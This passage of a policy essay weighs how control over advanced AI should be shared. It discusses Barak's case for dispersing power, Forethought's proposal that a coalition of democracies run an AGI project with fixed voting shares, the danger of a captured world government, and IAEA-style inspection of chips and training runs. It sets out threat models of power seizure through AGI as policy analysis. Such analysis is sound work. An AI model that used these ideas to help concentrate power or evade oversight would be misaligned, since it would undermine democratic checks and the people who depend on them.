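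Barak acknowledges the risks. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was tracking terrorists when Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance, but Barak thinks the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. He supports building guardrails into models but does not accept a model's good character as a substitute for democratic process. He also doubts that a society can concentrate power for safety and disperse it later, since revolutions that try this often end in authoritarian rule.

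History supports that last point, but Barak's examples involve threats that killed limited numbers of people. If a technology let any small group kill millions, giving everyone access to it would be much more dangerous than tolerating some spies. He also offers little detail on how to disperse systems that cost billions to build. Having five companies with frontier models is better than having one, but it still leaves control with very few people. Dispersal is hardest to defend for the specific abilities that would help someone make a virus, and easiest to defend for control over AI. For example, several institutions could have to agree before the army changes its models.

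### International control and the need for somewhere to escape to

A country that restrains its own developers may worry that a rival won't. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers an extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI gains such a lead that it becomes a world government in practice. Forethought argues that this possibility makes it more desirable for a coalition of democracies to run the project, rather than a single company or country, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. The argument is tentative and does not weigh every other consideration.

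Forethought would give each member a fixed number of votes, so that a country couldn't gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. Some members would have more votes than others, because with one vote per country, people in about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much say as an American. The arrangement would expire after some years, as the first agreement for the satellite organisation Intelsat did. The United States held about 61 percent of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40 percent. This is encouraging evidence that a leading country can agree to give up control. But the United States couldn't use satellites to disarm the other members, and a coalition with superintelligent AI might never feel obliged to renegotiate.

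Forethought leaves autocracies out of the coalition partly because of a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The share was lower but still large, at 31 percent, in the countries most likely to join. V-Dem also no longer rates the United States, which would probably have the most votes, as a liberal democracy. A coalition would make its members safer from one another, but outsiders would depend on the members' good intentions. Forethought accepts that outsiders would find a coalition harder to resist than a single country, because it would have more military power and could control the whole supply chain for chips.

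If somebody captured a government that covered the whole world, its victims would have nowhere to flee. Caplan worried that no free country would remain to undo the damage, but people would also lose the outsiders who have often exposed what governments were hiding. The scientists who revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, needed another country to defect to. Under a world government, no foreign radiation alarms, newspapers or courts would exist to help expose a secret laboratory.

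International control can take a weaker form that avoids this danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants around the world, but it has no army and cannot shut a plant down. It reports violations, and governments decide what to do. A similar agency for AI could count chips and check training runs, perhaps with the privacy techniques described above, and a despot who captured it would gain only inspectors and some sensitive records. But enforcement would be weak. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month and tested a bomb in 2006.
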